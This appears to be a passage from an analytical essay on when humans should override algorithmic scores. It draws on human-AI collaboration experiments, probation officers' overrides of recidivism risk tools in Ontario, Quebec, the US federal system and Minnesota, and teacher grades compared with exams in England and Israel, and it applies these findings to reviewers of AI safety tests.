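In a second experiment, telling participants which kinds of data the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it used that data. In a third, Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced error by 34% by steering participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm.

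*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* also proves, for simplified mathematical models, that when people make random errors, asking them only how much to adjust for information the algorithm lacks gives more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast. A complete forecast includes their errors about information the algorithm already has. If those errors have a standard deviation of 8 units, and errors about the information it lacks have an independent standard deviation of 6, the combined error has a standard deviation of 10 (the square root of 8² + 6²). Asking only for the adjustment reduces this to 6. A company could therefore ask a safety reviewer what she knows that the test didn't measure, and how much it should change the result, instead of asking how dangerous she thinks the model is.

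Professionals can also misjudge how much their information adds. Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues studied radiologists who had help from AI, and Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes their summary. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own information. They also ignored the overlap between the two, the double counting described earlier. Unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

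Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) came to a similar conclusion about fact-checking. People gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. The best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI's confidence was high and let people decide the uncertain ones with the AI's prediction shown. For a safety test, the equivalent would be allowing overrides only when a score is close to the threshold. That would prevent many poor overrides, but it would also rule out overrides based on decisive evidence when the score is far from the threshold. A broken leg is just as good a reason to doubt that someone will go to the cinema when the actuarial table gives a 90% chance as when it gives 55%.

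### People and AI systems together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer might with a test result.

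On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, outperforming people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, letting people decide lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

One experiment they describe used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks.

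| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

By departing from the AI, people spoiled four more answers per 100 than they corrected with the hotel reviews, but corrected 17 more than they spoiled with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. That seems plausible, but it is hard to apply to AI safety, where nobody knows whether the reviewers or the tests are more accurate.

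Overrides can also do harm even when they raise accuracy. In the earlier example, the reviewer who cleared six harmless models and one dangerous one raised accuracy from 89% to 94%, but she did more harm than good if a miss is as bad as ten false alarms.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, covering 420 papers, almost all of them new. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. In those, people working with the AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

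AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. But the overall result agrees with the 2024 analysis, which makes it more believable. Combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the researchers caution that other features of those experiments may explain this.

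### How much experts disagree

Even if overrides are right on average, the result may depend heavily on who happens to review the case. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test of this in *Noise* (2021). They asked underwriters at an insurance company to set premiums independently for the same five invented customers. They measured the disagreement between two underwriters by dividing the difference between their premiums by the average. Premiums of $7,250 and $12,750, for example, differ by $5,500, or 55% of their $10,000 average.

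The median difference between premiums at the company was 55%, about five times what most of the underwriters and executives had expected. An underwriter with a real customer could have asked questions, which might have made the difference smaller or larger.

The underwriters priced each case from scratch. Overrides leave less room for noise because the test result stands unless somebody changes it. In the example of 100 models, two reviewers who may only clear flagged models can disagree about at most 17. But those 17 include eight of the ten dangerous models, so the noise is confined to the cases where it can do the most damage.

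### The defence of expertise

Defenders of expert judgement reply that laboratory tasks leave out the local knowledge that good overrides depend on. In the MBA experiments, participants and the model had the same eight facts about each student. A real admissions officer might also know that an applicant had been caring for a dying parent during his exams. The model's better performance doesn't show whether someone who knows more should make the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues partly concede this, warning that the arrangements researchers choose to study may not be typical of those outside the laboratory.

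The private-information experiments answer the objection most directly. Participants knew something that the algorithm didn't, and they still used it badly until the experimenters changed how participants approached the task. The study of radiologists answers it in part, because they were professionals with information of their own. Local knowledge can still be useful, since the 34% improvement came from getting people to concentrate on it.

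However, an experimenter who gives participants private information can make sure that it is true and relevant. A safety reviewer has to notice the important fact, check it and decide how much it matters. Experience may make her better at this than an online participant, but she also has more opportunities to go wrong, for instance by treating a minor fact as a decisive reason for an override. Participants' lack of local knowledge is therefore a good reason to distrust laboratory estimates of how well overrides work, but the estimates could be too high or too low.

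Laboratory participants also have little reason to prefer one answer. Dietvorst and colleagues paid people for accurate forecasts, whether a particular student had done well or badly. These experiments therefore leave out the pressure that a pending launch puts on a reviewer. Wanting the launch to go ahead is probably a bigger problem than being in a hurry. Snyder and colleagues, whose work *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) summarises, found that people rely more on algorithms when they have to decide quickly, so a deadline alone could even reduce the number of overrides.

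## Field records of overridden scores

Probation officers override risk scores as part of their ordinary work, and criminal records later show who reoffended. Unlike most participants in laboratory experiments, the officers know things about each case that the formula leaves out, and they can get into trouble for a bad decision. The largest set of these records covers about 260,000 people. In nearly every published comparison, the tool's results predicted reoffending better before officers adjusted them. It is less clear how much this counts against overrides, because officers may not have been trying to predict reoffending in general and their decisions may have changed who reoffended.

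### From 43 questions to a risk band

Probation and prison services use the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI) to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. An assessor answers 43 yes-or-no questions. Eight are about criminal history, nine about education and work, and eight about alcohol and drugs. The rest cover family, leisure, companions, attitudes and antisocial behaviour. The person's score is the number of risk factors present, and it places them in one of five bands.

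| Score | Band |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Very low |
| 5–10 | Low |
| 11–19 | Moderate |
| 20–29 | High |
| 30–43 | Very high |

The band affects how closely officers supervise the person and how much treatment they arrange. Frechette and Lussier (2021), in *Betting Against the Odds*, explain that assessors also record dozens of facts that don't count towards the score, such as mental health problems or a refusal to admit the offence. Assessors may then override the band. The user guide lets them move a person up any number of bands but down only one, a mild form of the one-way right discussed earlier. The designers recommended overriding the band in about 5% of cases.

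Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, give two examples of when an override might be justified. An assessor might raise someone's risk band because the tool doesn't cover what drives their offending, or lower it because a person with a high score is physically incapacitated. The second example closely resembles Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg.

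### Accuracy before and after

Orton and colleagues examined the records of 40,539 people whom officers in Ontario assessed with a tool related to the LS/CMI. Officers overrode 15.4% of the risk bands, about three times the share that the LS/CMI's designers recommended. Of these overrides, 94.1% were upward, so officers raised the bands of about 5,900 people and lowered those of about 370. The adjusted bands generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

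Sexual offences account for a disproportionate share of overrides. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, found that officers overrode the bands of 35.1% of sexual offenders and 15.1% of other offenders. The original scores predicted reoffending about equally well in both groups, with an AUC among sexual offenders of 0.77 for any new offence and 0.74 for a new sexual offence. Overrides reduced accuracy in both groups, but more for sexual offenders, because officers raised these offenders' bands too much. Officers also based some adjustments on characteristics unrelated to risk.

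Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, report the same pattern for 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States, whom officers had assessed with a different tool. They also review several smaller studies. McCafferty (2015) found a drop in accuracy among 11,008 young people in Ohio, but it was not statistically significant. Guay and Parent (2018) studied 3,646 people in Canada, where officers had lowered 144 bands and raised 93. The adjusted bands were less accurate there too, so the problem isn't confined to upward overrides.

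These results are less independent than they look. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo published another study in 2015, on Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal offenders. It covered 26,450 people, compared with 26,150 in the 2012 study, and the two samples probably overlap heavily. Wormith also helped write the LS/CMI's manual and received royalties from its publisher, so he had some interest in finding that the tool works best without overrides. However, the override is part of the LS/CMI, so he was also criticising a feature of his own tool. The publisher, MHS, has accepted the criticism in *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, which acknowledges that clinical discretion makes risk assessments less valid.

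### An AUC below one half

Frechette and Lussier quote a much worse figure from another study of the Ontario tool, which covered 38,689 people. They give an AUC of 0.456 for the override and 0.740 for the score. Taken at face value, the override's AUC seems to mean that the adjusted bands predicted worse than chance.

That is almost certainly a misreading. If officers overrode 15.4% of bands, as in Orton and colleagues' data, then neither person's band changed in roughly 72% of the pairs of one person who reoffended and one who didn't. If the tool ranked these unchanged pairs as well as it ranked people in general, the AUC would still be about 0.53 even if the adjusted bands ranked every other pair wrongly.

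The figure more likely measures how well the override alone predicts reoffending. For a yes-or-no predictor like this, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of reoffenders who had an override and the share of everyone else who had one. A value of 0.456 would therefore mean that overrides were about nine percentage points less common among people who reoffended. We should expect this if officers mostly raise the risk level of people with low scores, since most of those people don't reoffend. The figure doesn't show whether officers chose the right people to raise.

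### How good an upward override has to be

Even the fall in AUC from the original to the adjusted bands is a harsher test of overrides than it seems. Suppose a tool has two bands with 100 people in each. Ten people in the low band and 40 in the high band reoffend, so the AUC is 0.70, counting a tie as half. An officer then moves 20 people from the low band to the high band.

| Reoffenders among the 20 people raised | AUC afterwards |
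|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.71 |

An officer who chose at random from the low band would raise two reoffenders on average. One who raised four would have picked people twice as likely to reoffend as the low band as a whole, but would still have lowered the AUC. An officer improves the AUC only if the people she raises reoffend at a higher rate than the two bands combined, whose rate here is 25%. The same condition applies to moves between neighbouring bands in a five-band tool.

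A lower AUC therefore shows that officers moved people too far or chose the wrong people, but not that they knew nothing. A better test of what they knew is to compare the people they moved to a higher band with those they left in the same original band. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten did this in 2016 with 58,524 assessments from the US federal system. As Cohen and colleagues summarise it, people whose bands officers had overridden reoffended at about the same rate as others in their original band. This is stronger evidence against the officers' judgement than the AUC results, because it suggests that their local evidence had no predictive value. The main alternative explanation is that closer supervision prevented some of the offences.

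### Which cases officers override

To find out whose scores are overridden, Frechette and Lussier studied 15,744 people who began provincial sentences in Quebec between 2008 and 2011. Officers used the LS/CMI and overrode the resulting risk band in only 650 cases (4.1%). They moved 497 people to a higher band, 62 of them by two bands, and 153 to a lower one.

Frechette and Lussier used a decision tree, a statistical method that repeatedly splits people into two groups by whichever characteristic best separates those with overrides from those without.

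| Group | Share overridden |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.1% |
| Score 0–10 | 12.6% |
| Score 0–10, violent or sexual offence | 29.8% |
| Score 0–10, violent or sexual offence, intimidating or controlling personality | 54.1% |
| Score 11–22 | 3.6% |
| Score 23–43 | 1.2% |

All the overrides in the 54.1% group were upward. Officers overrode the scores of people with regular jobs more than three times as often as those of people who were frequently unemployed (6.5% compared with 1.9%), although unemployment is one of the tool's risk factors. This is probably because people with jobs tend to have low scores, which leaves more room to raise them.

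Frechette and Lussier think officers often override scores for reasons other than correcting a prediction. The LS/CMI estimates the chance of any new offence, including minor ones, whereas an officer may care much more about a small chance of a serious assault. On this view, she can accept that a man is unlikely to reoffend and still want to watch him closely. If so, researchers who check whether her overrides predict reoffending in general aren't testing the judgement she made.

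This defence has some support. Laura Orton's master's thesis, *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), used the same 40,539 Ontario cases as the later article. For people convicted of violent or sexual offences, the original bands predicted most kinds of reoffending significantly better, but the adjusted bands predicted new sexual offences slightly better. The latter difference wasn't statistically significant, and Wormith and colleagues' results point the other way. Still, officers seem to do less badly when researchers measure the outcome officers worry about most.

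Even so, concern about serious offences doesn't justify deciding case by case. If a probation service wants closer supervision for violent offenders with low scores, it can write a rule that applies to all of them. In Quebec, officers left the band unchanged for nearly half of the people in the group whose band they were most likely to raise. The officers may have had good reasons that don't appear in the data, or the result may have depended on which officer was on duty. Frechette and Lussier can't tell which, because only one officer assessed each person. They also warn that officers may give too much weight to frightening but rare events.

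Fear of blame could have the same effect, since officers are more likely to get into trouble for too little supervision than for too much. Most overrides in these records are upward, so the records are decent evidence that people override in the direction that suits them, but weak evidence about the accuracy of downward overrides. Downward overrides are the main worry with AI developers, and they were rare even in Ontario.

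### Overrides near a cut-off

On the LS/CMI, a score of 10 falls in the low band and 11 in the moderate band, although the two scores differ by one answer out of 43. Officers might reasonably override scores more often near such a boundary, and earlier research suggests that they do. Frechette and Lussier cite a study of 1,770 sexual offenders in which overrides clustered near the cut-offs, and another in which only downward overrides clustered there.

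Their own data fit the second study better. People whose bands officers lowered scored on average 3.4 points above the next band down, compared with 4.9 points for people whose bands nobody changed. If officers had picked people at random from the moderate and high bands, and scores were spread evenly within each band, the average distance would be between 5 and 5.5 points. So officers seem to have favoured people who had only just crossed into their original band.

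The evidence for upward overrides is much weaker. People whom officers moved to a higher band were on average 3.2 points below the next band, compared with 3.7 for people without overrides. But most of those moved up came from the two lowest bands, which are only five and six points wide. Choosing people at random from these bands would give an average distance of 3 to 3.5 points, so an average of 3.2 shows no sign of clustering.

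Overrides can reasonably cluster near a cut-off. Two assessors can easily differ by a point or two when scoring the same person, so when a score is barely over the cut-off, fairly weak local evidence may justify moving it back. Mistaken overrides near the cut-off also do less harm, because someone who scores 11 is probably not much more likely to reoffend than someone who scores 10. A two-band upward override, like the 62 in Quebec, places a person among people with much higher scores.

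The less respectable explanation is that officers decide which band they want and override when the score narrowly fails to produce it. Either explanation would produce the same pattern. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether, among people with the same score, say 11, those whom officers moved to a lower band reoffended less often than those whose band they left unchanged. Allowing overrides only near the threshold, as the fact-checking experiments suggested, would still let people move a borderline case into the band they wanted.

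### Overrides with and without stated grounds

The US federal system allows overrides on both stated and unspecified grounds. Its tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, scores people from 0 to 18 on 15 items and sorts them into four bands. Judicial policy lets officers move people to a different band if they have been convicted of a sexual offence, have a pattern of persistent violence, have a severe mental illness, or are young and have a long criminal history. Officers can also override the score for any other reason they consider sufficient, if they write a full justification. A supervisor must approve both kinds of override. Cohen and colleagues recorded whether each person was rearrested within two years of the first assessment.

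| | People | Average score | Arrested within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assessed | 259,571 | 7.4 | 18.9% |
| Override for a sexual offence | 12,321 | 6.2 | 13.6% |
| Override on another stated ground | 1,931 | 8.5 | 23.8% |
| Override on unspecified grounds | 13,228 | 6.1 | 15.0% |

Nearly all the overrides were upward, but the people with overrides had a lower arrest rate than average (15.0% overall). The rates in the table rise and fall roughly with the original scores. The people whom officers moved for violence, mental illness or youth were arrested more often than average, but their original scores were also higher, so the table doesn't show whether those grounds helped predict arrest beyond what the scores already predicted.

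The rule on sexual offences shows that a ground stated in advance can still be a poor predictor. Officers used it to place many people in the highest supervision categories, even though this group had the lowest arrest rate in the table. A policymaker could reasonably defend the rule by citing the seriousness of sexual offences, since it exists to prevent those rather than offences such as shoplifting, but this defence doesn't make the rule any better at predicting new arrests in general.

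Orton and colleagues found that the use of overrides in Ontario varied by gender and race. Cohen and colleagues' figures imply that officers made overrides on unspecified grounds for about 6.3% of white people under federal supervision, 4.8% of black people and 4.0% of Hispanic people. A probation service therefore can't assume its overrides affect every group equally. These figures don't establish bias, however, because people with low scores are easier to move up a risk level and the groups may differ in their scores and offences.

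### Small studies and a committee that often disagreed

The clearest result in favour of overrides comes from research on an early version of the Ontario tool, cited by Frechette and Lussier, in which overrides improved prediction. The sample included only 19 overrides, 2.7% of the total. Officers who override so rarely may do so only in decisive cases, like the broken leg, but with 19 cases, two or three lucky guesses could produce the same result. Storey, Watt and colleagues (2012), in *Utilization and implications of the Static-99 in practice*, found the opposite with 30 cases. Clinicians who adjusted ratings from the Static-99, a widely used risk tool for sexual offenders, made them less accurate. Both results rest on too few cases to deserve much weight.

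Minnesota is at the other extreme. Before a prison releases someone convicted of a sexual offence, a committee assigns a risk level from 1 to 3, which determines how widely the authorities notify the community. The committee consists of the head of the prison or treatment facility, a police officer, a treatment specialist, a caseworker and someone who works with victims. It starts from the score on the MnSOST-3, a tool developed in Minnesota, but can consider other facts, such as a debilitating illness or the person's statement that he intends to reoffend.

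These facts are nearly ideal examples of a broken leg. But committees overrode the tool's result in about half of cases among people released in 2012, and facts like these are very unlikely to be that common. Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism* summarises a study by Grant Duwe and Michael Rocque (2018), which followed 650 people for four years and tested the overrides on 441 of them. The committees' levels predicted new sexual offences significantly less well than the levels based on the tool alone.

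The Minnesota result is also tentative. Police rearrested only 26 of the 650 people for a new sexual offence. At the same rate there would be about 18 in the group of 441, and moving one of those 18 from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUC by almost 0.06. Duwe also helped develop the MnSOST-3, and he and Rocque call their findings somewhat preliminary. The override rate may be the most useful finding, because five people with relevant expertise, reviewing each case together, still departed from the tool far too often for their overrides to count as exceptions.

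### When the override changes the outcome

When an upward override prevents reoffending, it makes the officer's judgement look wrong. Suppose 15% of people in the low band reoffend under ordinary supervision. An officer finds 100 people in that band whose real risk is 30% and moves them to a higher band, where closer supervision halves their risk. Fifteen of them reoffend instead of 30, but that is the same share as in the rest of the low band, so a researcher who looked only at the records would conclude that the officer had picked people at random.

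Downward overrides have the same problem in reverse. If an officer correctly judges that someone is less dangerous than his score indicates and lowers his band, he gets less supervision. If supervision works, this makes him more likely to reoffend, so the original score looks right. Effective supervision therefore makes overrides in both directions look less accurate than they were, and researchers who compare bands before and after adjustment will tend to underestimate what officers know.

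Nobody knows how large this effect is. It could be substantial, because Frechette and Lussier cite evidence that people with upward overrides saw their probation officers more often and got more intensive treatment. For this reason they chose not to judge whether the Quebec overrides were good decisions. But closer supervision can also help officers discover offences that would otherwise go unnoticed, which would make upward overrides look better than they were. Cohen and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out arrests for technical violations, such as breaking a condition of supervision, but an officer who visits someone every week may also learn more about ordinary crimes.

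Cohen and colleagues also matched people who had overrides with people who didn't but had similar recorded characteristics. Matching makes the comparison fairer, because people with overrides differ from others in many ways, including age and offence. It can't remove the effect of supervision, since the matched people received different amounts of it. Researchers also can't match people on a fact that only the officer knew, and the case for the override depends on that fact.

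Supervision would have to be remarkably effective to explain all the results. If officers in the 2016 federal comparison correctly identified people who posed extra risk, supervision must have cancelled that risk almost exactly. This could happen by chance in one study, but it becomes harder to believe as similar results accumulate from different tools and places. Most likely, many overrides had little predictive value, and the published figures make them look worse than they were.

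### Outcomes that nobody sees

A different problem arises when a decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. This can happen when a bank rejects a loan applicant, a judge detains a defendant before trial, a manager rejects a job applicant or a child-protection worker decides not to investigate a call. Researchers call this the **selective-labels problem** because the label they need, such as "reoffended" or "performed well", exists only for the selected cases.

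Suppose a tool recommends detaining 100 defendants because it estimates that 40% of them would commit a new crime if released. A judge overrides it and releases 40 of them, and eight (20%) commit a crime. That is half the rate the tool predicted, but there are two possible explanations, and the records would be identical under both. If the tool was right about the group, 32 of the 60 people still in jail (53%) would have committed a crime, and the judge was very good at telling who would commit one. If the tool was wrong and the real rate was 20% among both the released and the detained, the judge did no better than choosing at random.

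The studies of offenders in this section suffer less from this problem than studies of bail would. Everyone in Cohen and colleagues' data was under supervision, and everyone in the Minnesota study had left prison, so researchers could follow them whatever their band. The override changed their level of supervision but didn't remove them from the data.

Where outcomes are missing, researchers can learn from comparing lenient and strict decision-makers. Suppose a court randomly assigns similar groups of 100 high-scoring defendants to two judges. The strict judge releases 40, of whom eight commit a crime, and the lenient judge releases 60, of whom 18 do. If both judges rank defendants in the same order, the lenient judge released the same kinds of people as the strict judge plus 20 more, and those 20 account for the ten extra crimes. This suggests that about half of the next people the strict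 judge would have released would have committed a crime, so she was probably right to stop at 40.

The comparison works only if the judges agree about who is most dangerous, and they may not. It also gives no information about the 40 defendants both judges detained. And it requires many cases and several people who decide them separately, which AI developers don't have.

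## Teacher assessments compared with tests

Pupils usually sit a test whatever grade their teacher gives them, so researchers who study teachers' judgement have both a grade and a test result for nearly every pupil. This avoids most of the problem of missing outcomes. The researchers check whether the difference between the two results varies between groups of pupils.

Suppose the girls and boys in a school both average 60 on a maths test, but their teacher gives the girls 65 on average and the boys 62. She is generous to both groups, which a statistical correction could fix. The three-point gap between them is more worrying because it might mean she favours girls.

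### Why a gap isn't proof of bias

The grade and the test might also differ because they measure different things. A test takes an hour or two, whereas a teacher sees a year's work, including skills such as speaking that a written paper leaves out. If the girls worked more steadily through the year, their higher grades could be accurate. The test may also be biased. Wordy questions in a maths paper can lead pupils who are still learning English to score below their ability, and some schools may coach certain pupils so heavily that their scores overstate what they know.

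Luck in test scores can make an accurate teacher look biased. Many researchers compare pupils who have the same test score, assuming they are about equally good. Suppose real attainment averages 60 in group A and 50 in group B, and luck accounts for a fifth of the variation in test scores within each group. A pupil from group A who scores 55 was probably slightly unlucky, and a pupil from group B who scores 55 was probably slightly lucky. The best estimates of their real attainment are 56 and 54. A teacher who knew every pupil's attainment exactly would therefore grade group A two points higher on average at that test score, and she would look biased against group B however many pupils the researchers studied.

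### Ofqual's review

*Systematic divergence between teacher and test-based assessment* (Lee and Newton, 2021) reviewed 22 studies from the previous 30 years. Lee and Newton worked for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, which was about to rely on teachers' grades because the government had cancelled exams during the pandemic. They included only large quantitative studies that compared a teacher's assessment with a test result from about the same time. Seven used England's national assessments of pupils aged 7, 11 and 14. The others came from other countries' school systems or from research projects.

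| Group | Teachers' ratings compared with other pupils, usually at the same test score |
|---|---|
| Girls | Slightly higher in most studies |
| Ethnic minorities | Mixed: higher, lower and no different |
| Disadvantaged pupils | Usually lower in the UK, mixed elsewhere |
| Pupils with special educational needs | Lower in nearly every analysis |
| Pupils with English as an additional language | Usually no different, but sometimes lower in English |

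The results are most consistent for pupils with special educational needs and disadvantaged pupils, but luck in test scores would produce the same results, because these pupils have lower attainment on average. Teachers may well underrate them, but the agreement between studies is weaker evidence of this than it seems, since most of the studies could share the same flaw.

Lee and Newton also warn about publication bias. Journals may be more willing to publish studies that find a gap, so published studies may exaggerate how common gaps are. Many of the gaps are also small. A study of a million pupils can detect a difference that hardly affects anyone's grade.

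Some studies in the review suggest what influences teachers' ratings. Cornwell, Mustard and Van Parys (2013) found that American teachers rated girls higher than boys with the same test scores, but the gap almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for earlier teachers' ratings of the children's behaviour. The teachers seem to have rewarded good behaviour, which girls showed more often. In British data from the late 1960s, teachers were more likely to overrate attractive children. In New Zealand, teachers gave lower ratings to pupils in high-attaining classes than to pupils with the same test scores in weaker classes, presumably because they compared pupils with their classmates.

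The review also gives figures on how often teachers and tests agree. In England, they gave the same level to 71–79% of 11-year-olds, depending on the subject, but to only 49% of seven-year-olds in writing. Teachers could usually see the test results before they finalised their own assessments, and would probably have agreed with them less often otherwise. Dutch teachers, who also knew the test results, agreed with them for about 80% of pupils, compared with about 60% for Norwegian teachers, who didn't know them. The Netherlands and Norway used different scales and tests, so knowing the result may explain only part of the difference. In both countries, teachers who disagreed with the test were much more likely to give a higher grade than a lower one.

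### Ethnicity in English primary schools

Burgess and Greaves (2013), in *Test Scores, Subjective Assessment, and Stereotyping of Ethnic Minorities*, compared teachers' assessments of 11-year-olds in England with the pupils' results on externally marked tests. For the subject of English, they analysed about 2.3 million observations from 2002 to 2005. Among pupils with the same test result, teachers rated black and Pakistani pupils lower than white pupils, and Indian and Chinese pupils higher.

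The result for Indian pupils depends heavily on which pupils the researchers compare them with. Lee and Newton set out the steps, and the table shows how much more likely teachers were to underrate, relative to the test, an Indian pupil than a white one.

| Comparison | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All pupils | 2.1 |
| Pupils with the same test result | 1.7 |
| Also similar in characteristics such as sex, first language and special needs | About 0 |
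| Also in the same school | −1.8 |

Across the country, Indian pupils were more likely than white pupils to receive a lower level from their teacher than from the test. Within a school, they were less likely than similar white pupils to be underrated in this way. Both can be true because Indian pupils more often attended schools that underrated all pupils. The first row shows whether Indian pupils lose out overall, and the last shows whether teachers treat pupils differently. Changing the comparison rarely made this much difference for other groups.

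Burgess and Greaves think teachers rely on stereotypes formed locally. A teacher whose earlier pupils from one ethnic group did badly expects less of later pupils from that group, and the data supported this explanation. Luck in the tests could produce part of the pattern, because the groups that teachers rated lower also tended to have lower average scores in those years. But stereotyping is still plausible, and it doesn't require hostility. A teacher can learn a true fact about past pupils and apply it to a new pupil whose work already shows how good he is, which is another case of double counting.

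### Blind and non-blind exams in Israel

The best evidence of bias comes from Israel, where pupils take two exams for their final school certificate. They first take a school exam, which their own teacher marks. One to three weeks later, they take a state exam in the same format, with questions from the same bank. Two external examiners mark it without knowing the pupil's name or sex.

Lavy (2008), in *Do gender stereotypes reduce girls' or boys' human capital outcomes?*, compared state and school exam scores in nine subjects, using records from secular Jewish schools. In every subject, boys did worse relative to girls when their own teacher marked the exam, although Lavy had expected teachers to favour boys. The difference ranged from 0.053 standard deviations in literature to 0.180 in English, and was only borderline significant in chemistry. In English, boys scored 0.11 standard deviations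 higher than girls on the state exam but 0.07 lower on the school exam.

Lavy averaged the difference between each pupil's two scores and compared the average for boys with the average for girls, instead of comparing boys and girls with the same test score. Good and bad luck mostly cancel in such averages, so his result doesn't have the flaw described earlier. The two exams also cover the same material, which rules out many explanations other than bias. The blinding wasn't perfect, because an examiner might recognise handwriting as a girl's, and Hebrew verbs can reveal the writer's sex. But the gap was similar in subjects where pupils mostly choose from listed answers or write numbers.

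Teachers may have been marking boys down for bad behaviour. Lavy had no data on behaviour, so he used the previous year's school score in maths as a rough substitute. Taking it into account reduced the gap only from 0.118 to 0.104 in the pupils he could check. The size of the gap also varied with the teacher's age, sex and experience, which is hard to explain if pupils caused it. He concluded that teachers were biased against boys. This seems right for these schools, but it may not hold even for other schools in Israel. In *On The Origins of Gender Human Capital Gaps*, Lavy and Sand studied Israeli primary teachers and found that biases in favour of boys raised boys' later achievement and lowered girls'.

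The Israeli education ministry already monitored teachers' marks. If a school's average was at least 20 points above its state exam average, or at least 10 points below, the ministry could cut the weight of the school score from 50% to 30% or 10%. Schools that repeatedly broke the limits could lose the right to submit scores. These checks may have discouraged very generous marking, but they couldn't detect a bias against boys, because a teacher who adds three marks to every girl's score and takes three from every boy's leaves the average of a mixed class about the same.

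### When England replaced exams with teachers' grades

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams in England, including GCSEs, which pupils take at 16, and A levels, which decide most university places at 18. Schools instead submitted the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved, and ranked the pupils within each grade. Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, report that, as precautions, two teachers signed off the grades in each subject and the head declared that the grades were objective. Ofqual also asked schools not to tell pupils or parents the grades before results day, so that nobody could pressure the teachers.

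Ofqual planned to adjust these grades because some teachers are much more generous than others. The exam boards kept each school's ranking of its pupils but changed the number at each grade to fit the school's past results in that subject and its current pupils' earlier exam results. If a school gave six of its 20 history candidates an A and the formula allowed three, the top three in the ranking kept their A and the next three got a B, regardless of the quality of their work.

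*Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for 457,420 A level entries. The formula left 59% of teachers' grades unchanged, lowered 39% and raised about 2%. One pupil in ten lost three or more grades in total across their subjects.

The formula was weakest in small classes, where one or two unusual pupils can change the results from year to year. If fewer than five pupils in a school took a subject, the boards used the teachers' grades alone, and for groups of five to 15 they combined the teachers' grades with the formula's. This made statistical sense, because a weak test justifies more discretion. But teachers' grades were usually higher than the formula's, and private schools often had small classes. Ofqual (2020) told Parliament's education committee that it knew the exemption favoured those schools but could not find a solution.

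It also knew that the formula would grade outstanding pupils too low at schools with poor past results. It estimated that this affected about 0.2% of grades but couldn't tell in advance which ones needed correcting. Schools were supposed to identify them through appeals, which would have allowed overrides based on local evidence.

Pupils received the standardised grades on Thursday 13 August. Many were furious that a formula had lowered their grades for exams they had not been able to take. The following Monday, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, announced that pupils would receive the teachers' grade or the standardised one, whichever was higher (Taylor, 2020, *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*). The standardised grade was higher in only about 2% of A level entries, so the teachers' grade stood in the rest.

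Taking the higher of two grades raises results even if both grades are right on average. If their errors are independent and have a standard deviation of half a grade, the higher one will be about 0.28 grades too high on average. In 2020 the teachers' grades were already about half a grade above exam results in earlier years. Teachers needn't have been dishonest to produce this gap. Suppose each of ten pupils has a 60% chance of a B and a 40% chance of a C. A teacher who gives each pupil the most likely grade will award ten Bs, whereas an exam would produce about six Bs and four Cs. Honest predictions will also be too high overall if pupils do worse than usual on exam day more often than they do better.

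Ofqual's *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020) reports a comparison of teachers' grades with exam results from 2018 and 2019 by sex, ethnicity, first language, special needs and family background. Teachers' grades raised results for every group, by fairly similar amounts, and put none at a systematic disadvantage. The standardised grades would have followed the earlier patterns more closely, but the differences were small. Schools Week's *Exams 2020* reports a possible exception in about 6,300 GCSE entries, mostly from independent schools, where Ofqual found some evidence of overestimated grades, but the standardised grades had the same problem.

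This is good evidence that relying on teachers didn't harm the groups that Ofqual examined. It is a little surprising, because so many earlier studies found gaps. The teachers were predicting exam grades, so they may have reproduced the exams' own pattern, including any bias in it. The result isn't evidence that individual grades were accurate. Noden and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether the teacher or the formula was right about a particular pupil, because nobody sat the exams. If teachers had overrated half the pupils in every group by a grade and underrated the other half by the same amount, a comparison of group averages would not have shown the errors.

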